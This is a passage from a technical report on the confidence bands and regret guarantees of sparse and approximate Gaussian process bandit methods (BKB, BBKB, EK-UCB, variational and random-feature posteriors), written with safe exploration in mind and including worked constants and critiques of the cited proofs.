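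The posterior variance at xᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of K − K(K + σ_n² I)⁻¹K. Writing the first K as K(K + σ_n² I)⁻¹(K + σ_n² I) and subtracting gives

σ²(xᵢ) = σ_n² [ K(K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ ]ᵢᵢ = σ_n² ℓᵢ

The leverage score is the posterior variance divided by the noise variance, and the scores add up to the effective dimension d_eff. If BKB used the exact posterior variances, the expected number of inducing points would be at most q̄ · d_eff.

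*Analysis of Nystrom method with sequential ridge leverage scores* (2026) credits Alaoui and Mahoney with the definition and with the idea of sampling in proportion to these scores. Earlier methods sampled inputs uniformly, which works well if the largest score is small. If a learner has measured one region a thousand times and another once, the scores are very uneven, and uniform sampling would probably miss the single measurement.

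*Faster Low-Rank Approximation and Kernel Ridge Regression via the Block-Nyström Method* (2025) states the standard guarantee for the Nyström approximation Q of the kernel matrix K. With enough samples drawn by leverage score, the largest eigenvalue of K − Q is, with high probability, at most the noise variance σ_n², so the approximation error in any direction is also at most σ_n².

Computing exact leverage scores would take as long as exact GP inference, so BKB estimates them from its current inducing points, which it sampled using the previous estimates.

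### What the sampling guarantees

Theorem 1 of the BKB paper shows that these estimates do not drift. Choose an accuracy ε between 0 and 1, and let α = (1 + ε)/(1 − ε). Let T be the number of rounds and κ² an upper limit on k(x, x). If q̄ ≥ 6α ln(4T/δ)/ε², then with probability at least 1 − δ, in every round and for every candidate x,

σ²(x)/α ≤ σ̃²(x) ≤ α σ²(x)

and the number of inducing points is at most 3(1 + κ²/σ_n²) α q̄ d_eff.

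With ε = 1/2, α is 3, so the approximate standard deviation lies between 0.58 and 1.73 times the exact one. This bound rules out variance starvation from either cause. The number of inducing points rises with the effective dimension, so the model does not run out of degrees of freedom, and the DTC formula restores the prior variance far from the inducing points.

The proof is by induction over rounds. If the last set of inducing points was accurate, its variance estimates are within a factor α of the true variances, so each point's inclusion probability is high enough for its leverage score. No single coin flip can then change the approximation much, and a matrix version of Bernstein's inequality limits the combined effect of all the flips. The T inside the logarithm comes from adding up the failure probabilities over T rounds.

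This argument requires new coin flips in every round. Given everything that happened earlier, the new flips are independent of each other, even though the learner chose its actions using earlier inducing points. A scheme that requires less computation would keep the old set and only decide whether to add the newest input. Calandriello and colleagues left the analysis of this scheme open because existing proofs for such schemes assumed that the inputs arrive independently of the inducing points.

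### From accurate variances to a confidence band

Even with an accurate standard deviation, the band may be invalid because the approximate mean could still be wrong. The proof therefore considers the whole function. Any function in the RKHS can be written as f(x) = ⟨w, φ(x)⟩, where φ(x) is a possibly infinite vector of features and w is a vector of weights whose norm equals that of f. The exact band corresponds to an ellipsoid of weight vectors centred on the GP's estimate, narrow in directions that the data determine and wide in the others. At each x, the band spans the values of ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ for all w in the ellipsoid.

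BKB projects the features of the data onto the space that the inducing points span. The centre of its ellipsoid lies in this smaller space, but the ellipsoid extends into the full space, so it can contain a true function that the inducing points cannot represent. Its width in the directions outside the smaller space comes from the variance k(x, x) − q(x, x) that DTC restores. With SoR, the ellipsoid would be flat in those directions.

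The distance between the true weights and the centre has three parts. In units of σ̃(x), they are:

- B, the error from smoothing, as in the exact band;
- the noise term;
- B√ρ/σ_n, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of K − Q. This is the term that projection adds.

The inducing points depend on past noise, so the probability argument behind the exact band does not apply directly to the noise term. Calandriello and colleagues show that a projection never increases this term, whatever the projection depends on. The exact GP's noise bound therefore still applies, and the band remains valid for adaptively chosen data.

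For the third term, accurate sampling ensures that ρ ≤ σ_n²/(1 − ε). The multiplier in Theorem 2, converted to this report's units, is

β̃ = B(1 + 1/√(1 − ε)) + (2R/σ_n) √( α ln(κ²t) Σ σ̃²(x_s)/σ_n² + ln(1/δ) )

where t is the number of trials so far and the sum runs over them. The sum estimates d_eff and replaces the determinant in the exact multiplier, which would take cubic time to compute. The step that introduces ln(κ²t) is valid for σ_n² ≥ 1. A machine with less noise, such as the press, needs κ²t/σ_n² inside the logarithm.

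This part of the proof uses the coin flips only to limit ρ. The band still holds for any other choice of inducing points if the learner uses the actual value of ρ. The learner can also use the trace of K − Q, which is never smaller than ρ and takes order nm² operations to compute. In the earlier example with one reading at 0 and the inducing point at 1.5, ρ is 0.89 and σ_n is 0.1, so projection adds 9.5B to the multiplier. With B = 1 and δ = 0.01, the lower edge at 1.5 drops from 0.54 to about −3, and the learner rejects the input that DTC wrongly certified.

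### Low regret with a fixed accuracy

Theorem 2 also bounds the regret of BKB after T rounds. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

2(2α)^(3/2) √T · [ R d_eff ln(κ²T) + Bσ_n √(d_eff ln(κ²T)) + R ln(1/δ) ]

With ε = 1/2, this is about 3 ln T times the bound for exact GP-UCB.

BKB keeps regret low with a fixed ε, even though its approximate mean may never come close to the exact mean everywhere. A constant error in every round would add up to regret proportional to T, but the errors shrink at the actions BKB tries, and errors at actions it never tries add no regret. If BKB overestimates a poor action, it keeps trying that action until the action becomes an inducing point. The approximation there then improves, and BKB moves on to other actions.

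The band follows the same pattern because its projection error is a multiple of σ̃(x), which is large in rarely visited directions and small near frequent trials. Methods that approximate the kernel equally well everywhere, such as Fourier features on a grid of frequencies, lack this advantage, and the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of input variables.

A safe explorer cannot rely on this kind of correction, but the band holds without it in every round for all candidates, including those the learner has never tried.

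At the growth rate of d_eff given earlier for Matérn kernels, the regret bound grows more slowly than T only if there are fewer than 2ν input variables. This matters for control because, with ν = 3/2, the bound is uninformative for three or more variables. The usual analysis of exact GP-UCB has the same limitation.

### The constants

Suppose ε = 1/2, T = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and κ² = σ_n² = 1. Then q̄ must be at least 18 · ln(80,000)/0.25, or about 813. The limit on the number of inducing points is 3 · 2 · 3 · 813 · d_eff, or about 14,600 · d_eff, which is many times the number of observations.

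The limit is loose, but BKB would still keep nearly every point. With k(x, x) = 1, n measurements cannot reduce σ²(x)/σ_n² below 1/(n + 1), a value they reach only if all of them are at x. With q̄ = 813, every inclusion probability is therefore 1 for at least the first 812 trials, whatever the function and wherever the learner measures. During those trials, BKB gives the same posterior as an exact GP but takes more computation.

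After that, savings begin roughly when n exceeds q̄ · d_eff. The table assumes exact variances and holds d_eff at 10.

| Rounds T | Required q̄ | Average number of inducing points, at most | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 813 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 979 | 9,800 | 98% |
| 100,000 | 1,144 | 11,400 | 11% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,310 | 13,100 | 1.3% |

Tuning ε barely helps, since no value brings q̄ below 751 for 1,000 rounds. A tighter count of the failure probabilities in the same proof would lower q̄ from 813 to about 510, which is still far too high for a run of that length. Low noise raises the guaranteed limit on size through the factor 1 + κ²/σ_n². For a sensor like the one on the press, with σ_n = 0.1, the limit rises to about 740,000 · d_eff.

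None of this puts a certificate at risk, because a learner that keeps all its data has an exact posterior. But the user loses the speed that approximation was meant to provide.

The multiplier is also large. In the earlier example with B = 2, δ = 0.01 and a log-determinant of 20, the exact multiplier was 7.4. If R = σ_n = 1 and the estimate of d_eff after 1,000 trials is 5, projection alone would raise the multiplier to 10.2, but the formula in Theorem 2 gives 25.6. Most of the increase comes from replacing the determinant with a quantity that is easier to compute and from using a looser noise inequality, so a more careful calculation could remove much of it. With the current formula, the band is about 3.5 times as wide as the exact one, and shrinking it to the same width by repeating trials at one input would take about 12 times as many trials.

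With the same numbers, the regret bound is about 47,000. A function with norm at most 2 and κ² = 1 stays between −2 and 2, so regret over 1,000 rounds cannot exceed 4,000. The bound first falls below this trivial limit of 4 per round after about 400,000 rounds, if d_eff stays at 5.

### Batches, and experiments with q̄ = 2

Even with few inducing points, BKB is slow because it redraws them in every round. Each redraw changes the approximate kernel, so BKB must recompute every candidate's variance, which takes m² operations per candidate with m inducing points. After t trials, an exact GP that stores results for a fixed list of candidates updates each variance in about t operations. BKB is therefore faster only if m² is smaller than t, which after 10,000 trials means fewer than 100 inducing points.

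*Near-linear Time Gaussian Process Optimization with Adaptive Batching and Resparsification* (Calandriello, Carratino and colleagues, 2020) addressed this with a batched version, BBKB. It keeps the inducing points and the mean fixed for a whole batch of trials and updates only the variances. These do not depend on the measured values, so the learner can run the batch in parallel.

During a batch the standard deviations shrink while the mean stays the same, so the band could become too narrow. The standard deviation at any input can shrink by at most a factor of 1 + Σ σ̃²(x_s)/σ_n², where the sum covers the trials in the batch and uses the variances from the start of the batch. BBKB ends the batch before this factor exceeds a limit C̃ and multiplies β̃ by C̃ to keep the band valid. It redraws the inducing points on the order of d_eff times in a run instead of T times, so for a fixed list of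 candidates its total running time grows almost linearly with T.

BBKB also has a tighter multiplier, which sums ln(1 + 3σ̃²(x_s)/σ_n²) over the trials instead of bounding the determinant through d_eff. In the example above, this multiplier is at least 14.8 before applying the factor C̃, compared with 25.6. The regret bound is 55C̃³ times that of GP-UCB.

The 2019 paper contains only a small simulation, so the experimental evidence for this family starts with BBKB. Calandriello and colleagues turned two regression datasets into optimization problems: Abalone, with 4,177 candidates, and Cadata, with 20,640. Both have eight input variables. They scaled the target values to lie between 0 and 1, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and ran each method ten times for 10,000 rounds. BBKB had the lowest regret on both datasets and took much less time than the other methods.

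In a third test, they searched 12,416 neural network designs, starting from 2,000 random evaluations. BBKB's best design was as good as the one found by an evolutionary search. Without the 2,000 evaluations, BBKB did better than the evolutionary search.

All of these runs used q̄ = 2. The BBKB theorem requires q̄ ≥ 72C̃ ln(4t/δ), which is at least 1,426 with their settings after 10,000 rounds. At q̄ = 2, the probability bound in the proof exceeds 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee for these runs.

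The results show that a small inducing set, redrawn according to variance, is good enough for optimization. They cover regret, batch size and running time, none of which shows how often the function falls outside the confidence band. Evidence for safety would require that count. A learner with q̄ = 2 could also compute the trace of K − Q after each redraw and widen its band accordingly.

### Adding points without removing any

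Zenati, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Kernel UCB for Contextual Bandits*, studied problems in which the learner sees a new context, such as a user's profile, before each choice. Because the contexts change, the learner cannot store results for a fixed list of candidates. Their algorithm, EK-UCB, considers each new input once, adds it to the inducing points with a probability proportional to its estimated leverage score, and never removes a point once added. Because the set only grows, processing a new observation usually takes order m² operations for m inducing points, and the whole run takes order CTm² for T rounds with C candidates each.

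Their confidence lemma holds for any projection, and its multiplier depends explicitly on ρ, the largest eigenvalue of K − Q. The sampling rule keeps ρ below a user-chosen level. If this level equals the regularization parameter, which plays the role of σ_n², the regret matches that of the exact algorithm up to logarithmic factors. Zenati and colleagues also let this parameter grow with T. Their bound then grows as T^0.9 for a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 and six input variables, whereas BKB's is uninformative.

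The number of inducing points is at most 9 ln(2T/δ)² · d_eff. For T = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this limit is about 1,010 · d_eff, which is far below BKB's limit but still more than the 1,000 data points.

In EK-UCB, the learner uses its current inducing points to choose each input, which is the kind of scheme the 2019 paper left open. Zenati and colleagues take the guarantee on ρ from earlier work on online kernel learning. Anyone basing a certificate on EK-UCB should check that this guarantee holds when inputs depend on earlier inducing points, or compute ρ from the data.

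Their experiments also test BKB, adapted to contexts. In a synthetic problem with five context variables and one action variable, BKB kept nearly every observation as an inducing point. It matched the exact method's regret but ran more slowly because building the set took time. EK-UCB did the same when they required a very accurate projection. At the recommended setting, EK-UCB gave the best compromise between regret and running time. In a second problem, both EK-UCB and batched BKB were faster than the exact method, and EK-UCB had lower regret than batched BKB. They averaged the results over only three runs and replaced the theoretical multiplier, which they found too pessimistic, with a fixed value.

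### Rewards chosen by an adversary

Two papers from May 2026 drop the assumption that the reward function is fixed. An adversary may choose a new one in every round, as long as the function's norm stays below B. The learner keeps a probability for each action and raises it for actions that seem to have done well.

Iwazaki (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Adversarial Kernelized Bandits*, proved that the regret of such an algorithm grows as √(Tγ_T), up to logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can do substantially better with a squared exponential kernel or a Matérn kernel with ν > 1. The exact version takes on the order of N³ operations per round for N actions. A second version uses leverage-score sampling to reduce this to Nγ_T² + γ_T³, up to logarithmic factors, with the same regret rate. For 10,000 actions and γ_T = 50, this reduces the count from 10¹² operations to about 2.5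 × 10⁷. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, which in BKB were large enough to cancel the savings for short runs.

Zhang, Scarlett and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret in Adversarial Kernel Bandits*, independently found nearly the same algorithm and a matching rate in terms of the effective dimension. They discuss the Nyström version only briefly.

Leverage-score sampling thus preserves regret rates well beyond the setting of BKB. A safe explorer could not use these adversarial algorithms without modification, because they could select any action in any round. If the function can change arbitrarily between rounds, the explorer also cannot use past measurements to certify that an action is still safe.

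## Proved confidence intervals for Nyström and variational posteriors

BKB obtains its guarantee by redrawing the inducing points after every trial. Most users instead fit a variational sparse GP with standard software and choose the inducing points in some other way. This GP has the same mean and variance as DTC. By several theorems, a multiple of its standard deviation is a valid error bar if the low-rank matrix Q is close enough to the kernel matrix K. Some of these results measure closeness by comparing the whole approximate posterior with the exact one. Others use only the largest eigenvalue of K − Q and require far fewer inducing points for rough kernels.

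### How many inducing points make the posteriors agree

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the approximate and the exact posterior is zero only if the two are identical. Burt, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2019), in *Rates of Convergence for Sparse Variational Gaussian Process Regression*, proved that it can approach zero as the number of data points n grows, even if the number of inducing points m grows much more slowly. They assume that the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. They sample the inducing points from these inputs, giving each set a probability proportional to the determinant of its kernel matrix, which makes sets of closely spaced points unlikely.

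For a squared exponential kernel and normally distributed inputs with d coordinates, a number of inducing points m of order (ln n)^d is enough. Suppose there is one input variable with a standard normal distribution, the length scale and noise variance are both 1, and the mean squared reading is 5. With probability 0.99, the theorem then guarantees a divergence of at most about 0.001 for 10,000 observations and 43 inducing points, and at most about 0.00001 for a million observations and 62 inducing points. The required m depends much more on d than on n. With six variables and 10,000 observations, (ln n)^d is about 610,000, which exceeds the number of observations.

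The proof uses t, the trace of K − Q, which is the total variance that the inducing points leave unexplained at the tried inputs. If the readings come from the GP prior, the expected divergence lies between t/(2σ_n²) and t/σ_n². For a smooth kernel, t shrinks roughly geometrically as m grows, so a few more inducing points offset a tenfold increase in n. If m stays fixed, t grows with n and the approximation gets worse. Burt, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2020), in *Convergence of Sparse Variational Inference in Gaussian Processes Regression*, also proved lower bounds showing that, for this kernel and normally distributed inputs, no placement of the inducing points can improve on the growth rate in n.

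### From a small divergence to an error bar at one action

These guarantees hold on average over data sets and random inducing points, and the sharper versions also average over functions drawn from the prior. Markov's inequality turns them into bounds that hold with probability 1 − δ but are larger by a factor of 1/δ. These bounds still assume that the inputs are drawn from a fixed distribution, which is not the case when a learner chooses its own inputs.

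A moderate divergence also says little about any single prediction. Burt and colleagues cite examples of normal distributions whose means differ by an amount exponentially large in the divergence. Below 0.1, however, they prove that at every input x

|μ̃(x) − μ(x)| ≤ σ(x)√(2KL) and |σ̃²(x)/σ²(x) − 1| < √(6KL)

Together with the exact band, this gives a band for the sparse GP. In the earlier example with an exact multiplier of 7.4, the sparse GP's multiplier is 7.8 if the divergence is 0.001, 8.7 if it is 0.01 and 16.5 if it is 0.1. Above 0.1, the result gives no band.

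The user can check the divergence without computing the exact posterior. For any readings y and any inducing points,

KL ≤ ( t + t‖y‖²/(t + σ_n²) ) / (2σ_n²)

This inequality is deterministic, so it holds however the learner chose its inputs. The exact band is also valid for adaptively chosen data, so the combined band is too, provided the user replaces the determinant in β with an upper bound, such as det(I + Q/σ_n²) exp(t/σ_n²).

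The check is strict, though, even in a tighter version that uses the largest eigenvalue in the second term. With 10,000 readings whose mean square is 2 and a noise variance of 1, that eigenvalue must be below about 0.00001 before the bound can fall to 0.1.

A sparse GP can predict well even when it fails such a test. In experiments with a Matérn kernel, *Contraction rates for sparse variational approximations in Gaussian process regression* (2021) used just enough inducing variables for the approximate posterior to approach the true function at the best possible rate, and the divergence grew with n. But that work measures convergence by the error averaged over inputs, so the error could still be large where the safety margin dips over a narrow region.

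### What the approximate variance contains

Vakili and colleagues bypassed the exact posterior and compared the sparse prediction directly with f. Write the approximate mean as μ̃(x) = v(x)ᵀy, where v(x) holds the weight of each reading. For a function g, let Πg be its projection, the weighted sum of the functions k(·, z_j) that agrees with g at every inducing point. Their Theorem 3.2 states that σ̃²(x) is the sum of three terms:

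- the largest value of (g(x) − Πg(x))² over functions g with norm at most 1, which is the projection error at x;
- the largest value of (g(x) − Σ vᵢ(x)g(xᵢ))² over functions g of norm at most 1 that the inducing points can represent, which is the prediction error that would remain with a perfect sensor;
- σ_n²‖v(x)‖², which is the effect of noise.

The example with one reading at 0 and an inducing point at 1.5 shows how differently these terms can combine.

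| Input | Projection | Noise-free prediction | Noise | Total σ̃² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.895 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.904 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.087 |

The total variance is small at the inducing point, but DTC's prediction there is poor because the variance omits a fourth source of error. The sparse model treats each reading as a measurement of Πf(xᵢ), while the sensor measures f(xᵢ). The difference acts like extra noise in the data, except that it does not average out.

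### The confidence interval and λ_max

λ_max, the largest eigenvalue of K − Q, limits this fourth error. (The analysis of BKB used the same quantity under the name ρ.) It has a direct meaning: if we square the missing part f − Πf at each tried input and add up the squares over all n trials, the total is at most λ_max B². So λ_max ≤ σ_n² means that the missing part, summed over the whole data set, amounts to no more than B² times the variance of a single reading.

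Theorem 3.5 of Vakili and colleagues applies if the inputs and inducing points do not depend on the noise. For any one input x, each of the inequalities f(x) ≥ μ̃(x) − βσ̃(x) and f(x) ≤ μ̃(x) + βσ̃(x) then holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where

β = (2 + √λ_max/σ_n) B + (R/σ_n) √(2 ln(1/δ))

The paper writes C_k for B and τ for σ_n. The proof splits the error into four parts. The projection error at x and the noise-free prediction error are each at most Bσ̃(x), which gives the 2 in the bound. The part of f missing from the approximation at the tried inputs contributes at most B√λ_max‖v(x)‖, and the noise contributes at most R‖v(x)‖√(2 ln(1/δ)). Since σ_n‖v(x)‖ is at most σ̃(x) by Theorem 3.2, these last two parts are also bounded by multiples of σ̃(x).

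The table uses B = 2, R = σ_n and δ = 0.01. Its last column splits δ over 1,000 candidate actions.

| λ_max | Factor on B | β for one input | β for 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact GP, same assumptions | 1 | 5.0 | 6.8 |
| 0 | 2 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| σ_n² | 3 | 9.0 | 10.8 |
| 100σ_n² | 12 | 27.0 | 28.8 |

Because the proof is loose, the multiplier stays above the exact GP's value at λ_max = 0, even if every tried input is an inducing point. The two parts of f are orthogonal and the first two variance terms add up to at most σ̃²(x), so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the errors from the two parts add up to at most Bσ̃(x). The 2 in the multiplier can therefore be replaced by 1, as in the BKB analysis, which lowers every β for the sparse GP in the table by 2.

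If the inducing points leave a variance of σ_n²/10 unexplained at some input, 1,000 trials at that input are enough for λ_max to reach 100σ_n². If the inducing points stay fixed, λ_max can grow in proportion to n and the multiplier in proportion to √n, which cancels the benefit of collecting more data.

A supporting lemma in the paper incorrectly states that σ̃ never falls below the exact σ. The displaced inducing point is a counterexample, and the lemma can also fail when λ_max is below σ_n². Theorem 3.5 does not depend on the lemma, so the interval remains valid. The paper's convergence and regret theorems do use it, but a weaker statement is enough for them. If λ_max ≤ σ_n², the same split of f into two parts shows that σ̃ and σ differ by at most a factor of 1.62 in either direction. Using this bound instead roughly doubles the constants in those theorems and leaves the rates unchanged.

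### Covering every input

For a finite list of actions, dividing δ by the length of the list makes the interval uniform, and the table shows how little this costs. For a continuous range of inputs, Corollary 3.7 places a fine grid over the range and adds an allowance for the gaps:

f(x) ≥ μ̃(x) − 2/n − β̃(σ̃(x) + 2/√n)

Here β̃ is the earlier multiplier with δ divided by twice the number of grid points, which grows as a power of n. The kernel must be smooth enough, as the squared exponential kernel and Matérn kernels with ν > 1 are.

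The allowance 2β̃/√n does not shrink where the learner has measured often, and it is too large to be useful for small data sets. Suppose there is one input variable, B = 2, R = σ_n = 1, δ = 0.01, λ_max = σ_n², and the unspecified constant in the grid size is 1. After 100 observations, β̃ is 11.3 and the total allowance is 2.3, although f cannot exceed 2. After 10,000 observations, the total allowance is 0.25. A finer grid would reduce the allowance and raise β̃ only slightly, so anyone who wants a certificate for a continuous range should choose the grid for that purpose instead of using the corollary as it stands.

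Both results hold for a single fixed n. A learner that checks the band after every trial must also divide δ among the trials, which again adds only a logarithmic term.

### Required numbers of inducing points

The interval is useful if λ_max is about σ_n² or less. Vakili and colleagues obtain such a λ_max by leverage-score sampling, with at most 384 d_eff ln(3d_eff/δ) inducing points. The next table compares the growth rates with those for a vanishing divergence. The last column leaves out logarithmic factors for the Matérn kernel.

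| Kernel | Small KL, determinant sampling | Small KL, leverage scores | λ_max ≤ σ_n² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | (ln n)^d | (ln n)^d ln ln n | (ln n)^(d+2) |
| Matérn | n^(2d/(2ν−d)) | n^(2d/(2ν+d)) ln n | n^(d/(2ν+d)) |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2, d = 1 | n | n^(1/2) ln n | n^(1/4) |

For the Matérn kernel, the improvement is large. Vakili and colleagues overstate it by comparing their result with the determinant-sampling rate, because Burt and colleagues also have a better rate for leverage scores. With ν = 3/2 and three variables, even that better rate reaches n, while the condition on λ_max needs only about √n. For the squared exponential kernel, the stated rates are in the opposite order, but the last column uses a limit on the information gain that holds for any inputs, whereas the KL results assume a fixed input distribution.

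The constants are as discouraging as BKB's. With d_eff = 10 and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 31,000 inducing points. But Theorem 3.5 holds for any inducing points chosen without regard to the noise, so a user can start with a few hundred and add more if the trace t, an upper bound on λ_max, makes the multiplier too large.

### Why the inputs must not depend on the noise

The multiplier in Theorem 3.5 contains no information gain or determinant, so it does not grow as the learner collects data. This is possible because the weights v(x) depend only on the inputs and inducing points. If these are fixed before the noise occurs, the noise term v(x)ᵀε is a sum of independent errors with fixed weights.

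This argument fails when a learner chooses its measurements based on earlier readings. For example, suppose it measures a gain once, then repeats the measurement and averages the results only if the first reading is low. Averaging reduces the error in readings that are low by chance, but those that are high by chance go uncorrected. Its estimates are therefore too high on average, which is dangerous when they are used to set a safety margin. A safe explorer's readings determine which actions it may try next, so the theorem does not cover its data as they stand.

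Vakili and colleagues satisfy the condition with an optimizer called S-BPE (sparse batched pure exploration), which adapts an exact method by Li and Scarlett. It keeps a list of candidates that might still be the best and works through the trials in batches:

1. Within a batch, always try the remaining candidate with the largest σ̃, computed from this batch's inputs only. Choose the inducing points from these inputs by leverage score.
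2. At the end of the batch, use its readings to compute μ̃ and the confidence interval of every remaining candidate.
3. Remove each candidate whose upper limit lies below the highest lower limit of any other.
4. Start the next batch with no data.

Because the variance does not depend on the readings, nothing S-BPE chooses within a batch depends on that batch's noise. Readings from earlier batches do affect which candidates remain, so S-BPE discards those readings. The waste is modest because the batches grow quickly. With 10,000 trials, the first four batches contain 100, 1,000, 3,163 and 5,625 trials, and the last contains the remaining 112.

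The regret bound for S-BPE grows as √(Nγ_N) over N trials, up to logarithmic factors, compared with γ_N√N for BKB. For the squared exponential and Matérn kernels, the S-BPE bound matches known lower bounds up to logarithmic factors. With ν = 3/2 and three variables, where BKB's bound is uninformative, the S-BPE bound grows as N^0.75. The total computation is of order N²γ_N², the same as for BKB, excluding the search for the candidate with the largest variance. The paper is purely theoretical. S-BPE has no safety constraint, and its first batch spreads trials over the whole list of candidates.

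### Sparse Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling draws a random function from the posterior and tries the action at which that function is highest, so every choice depends on earlier noise. *Scalable Thompson Sampling using Sparse Gaussian Process Models* handles this by starting from an exact band that allows adaptive choices. If σ is at most a·(σ̃ + ε) and the approximate mean is within cσ of the exact one, then with probability at least 1 − δ

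|f(x) − μ̃(x)| ≤ a ( B + R√(2(γ_n + 1 + ln(1/δ))) + c ) (σ̃(x) + ε)

The lemma holds for any approximate GP that meets the two conditions. Its multiplier includes γ_n, which widens the intervals to allow for a learner that chooses inputs based on earlier observations. With γ_n = 10, B = 2, R = 1, δ = 0.01 and a perfect approximation, the multiplier is 7.6, compared with 5.0 for an exact GP whose inputs are chosen independently of the noise.

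To find a and c for a sparse GP, the paper adapts the 2019 KL bounds to inputs that the learner chooses. Its value of c depends on the kernel, the noise level and the number of inducing points, but not on B or the size of the readings. This value cannot be right for every fixed function, because both means are linear in the readings. Multiplying the function and the noise by 1,000 therefore multiplies the gap between the means by 1,000 but leaves σ unchanged. The formula resembles the KL bound for readings drawn from the prior. For a certificate, a user would have to use the actual readings to bound the divergence, as described above.

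The regret bound has the same order as that of exact Thompson sampling. For a Matérn kernel, the bound requires about n^(2d/(2ν−d)) inducing points. With ν = 3/2 and one variable, this is about n points, so the approximation saves no computation.

The 2021 experiments used a more practical version. On two test functions with four and six variables, sparse Thompson sampling with 250 or 500 inducing points ran 50 batches of 100 trials and found better solutions than exact methods that stopped at 750 trials. Choosing the inducing points by k-means clustering worked best, although this choice has no guarantee. In a search through 2.3 million molecules, sparse Thompson sampling with 2,000 inducing points matched an established neural network method in a single run. All these runs omitted the widening factor that the theorem requires, and they measured solution quality, not how often f left the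 confidence band.

### Other kinds of noise

If the noise is bounded, its effect on the prediction can be bounded deterministically. Wakulicz, Lee and colleagues (2022) derived such a bound in *Informative Planning for Worst-Case Error Minimisation in Sparse Gaussian Process Regression*, for robots that map a quantity such as salinity. If none of the n readings is off by more than E, the noise changes the prediction by at most E√n‖v(x)‖, however the robot chooses its path. But with 10,000 readings, √n is 100, while the corresponding factor in Theorem 3.5 is 3.0 at δ = 0.01.

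Their bound also assumes that the true function lies in the kernel's function space. For a sparse kernel such as q, this means the inducing points can represent the function exactly, so the bound has no terms for projection error. The missing terms can be taken from the proof of Theorem 3.5, because its treatment of projection does not involve the noise.

Vakili and colleagues also give a variant of their interval for unbounded noise with heavier tails than a normal distribution. It requires only that the noise have a finite moment generating function near zero, and for small δ the interval's noise term grows as ln(1/δ) instead of √ln(1/δ). *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) also develops uniform bounds, again with a known norm bound B.

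*Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) proves a confidence band that holds for all inputs and all n at once, rather than for a fixed n. The band includes the projection error as an explicit extra term. The result applies to features that the user fixes in advance, not to inducing points that depend on the data.

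## Using fixed features and adding their error to the band

Most sparse methods place their inducing points mainly where the learner has measured. The learner can instead fix a finite set of features before the first trial, bound the distance between the true function and the closest combination of those features, and widen the confidence band by that bound. Fixed features cannot depend on the noise, so the probability argument behind the exact band still holds when the learner uses earlier results to choose its inputs. The approach is practical only if a manageable number of features keeps the bound small.

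### A small kernel error can cause a large posterior error

The usual guarantee for random Fourier features is that, with enough features, the approximate kernel φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) is within ε of k(x, x′) for all pairs of inputs in a bounded region, with high probability over the draw of frequencies. The required number of features D grows as 1/ε².

A bound on the error in each kernel value does not by itself bound the error in the posterior, which combines all the kernel values through a matrix inverse. One result is variance starvation, where the approximation underestimates the variance. Far from the data, the exact kernel values are nearly zero, but the approximate values with D features are typically about 1/√D. Each of these false correlations removes about 1/D of the variance. With 1,000 features, a typical kernel value is off by only 0.03, but 500 well-separated observations with little noise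 remove about half of the variance.

Chowdhury and Gopalan (2019), in *Bayesian Optimization under Heavy-tailed Payoffs*, bounded this effect for any feature approximation. If the kernel error is at most ε and k(x, x) is at most 1, their proof shows that the approximate variance differs from the exact one by at most

ε (1 + n/σ_n²)² + ε² n/σ_n²

The noise-free part of the mean shifts by at most Bε(n/σ_n² + n²/σ_n⁴). With 1,000 observations, σ_n = 1 and ε = 0.03, the bound on the variance error is about 30,000, which is useless because the variance cannot exceed 1. Reducing this bound to 0.01 would require ε = 10⁻⁸ and therefore on the order of 10¹⁶ random features. This worst-case bound may be far too pessimistic for a particular data set, but a certificate requires some bound, and random features are impractical under this one.

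### A random-feature band for control

In *Random Features Approximation for Control-Affine Systems*, Kazemian, Sattar and Dean (2024) tried to add the kernel error to the band. In a control-affine system, the state's rate of change is one function of the state plus another function of the state times the control input u. Many robots have this form. The learner predicts how fast a certificate function, such as a Lyapunov or control barrier function, will change under each possible u. Kazemian and colleagues designed features that are also affine in u. The safety constraint then becomes a second-order cone constraint, which standard solvers handle quickly.

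Their Proposition 12 bounds the prediction error by

βσ̃ + ε(ν‖u‖ + ι‖u‖² + Δ)

where ν, ι and Δ depend on the data, the kernel and the noise. The failure probability has two parts, one for the noise and one for an unlucky draw of frequencies.

The proof does not establish this band. It starts by bounding the absolute kernel error between two inputs with controls u and u′ by ε(uᵀu′ + 1), which can be negative. For a single control with u = 1 and u′ = −2, the bound is −ε. A later step assumes that σ + σ̃ ≤ 1 and concludes that |σ − σ̃| ≤ |σ² − σ̃²|, but the assumption implies the reverse inequality. If the exact variance is 0.01 and the approximate one is 0, the variances differ by 0.01 but the standard deviations differ by 0.1. The proof also bounds the size of the readings by the noise alone, leaving out the function being measured.

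All three errors can be corrected, but doing so widens the band. The correct inequality is |σ − σ̃| ≤ √|σ² − σ̃²|, so the added term shrinks as √ε, and halving that term takes 16 times as many random features.

Proposition 12 avoids the growth with n² by assuming a noise variance of nλ, which increases with the number of observations, n. But under this assumption, n measurements at one input leave a variance of λ/(1 + λ) there, however large n becomes, so the learner could never certify an action with a small margin by repeating it.

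In their simulations, Kazemian and colleagues controlled a double pendulum using only the predicted mean, without the band. They used one random feature per basis for every five data points. Their controllers balanced the pendulum, while one based on an incorrect physical model failed. The result supports using random features for prediction but provides no evidence about their error bars.

### Quadrature Fourier features

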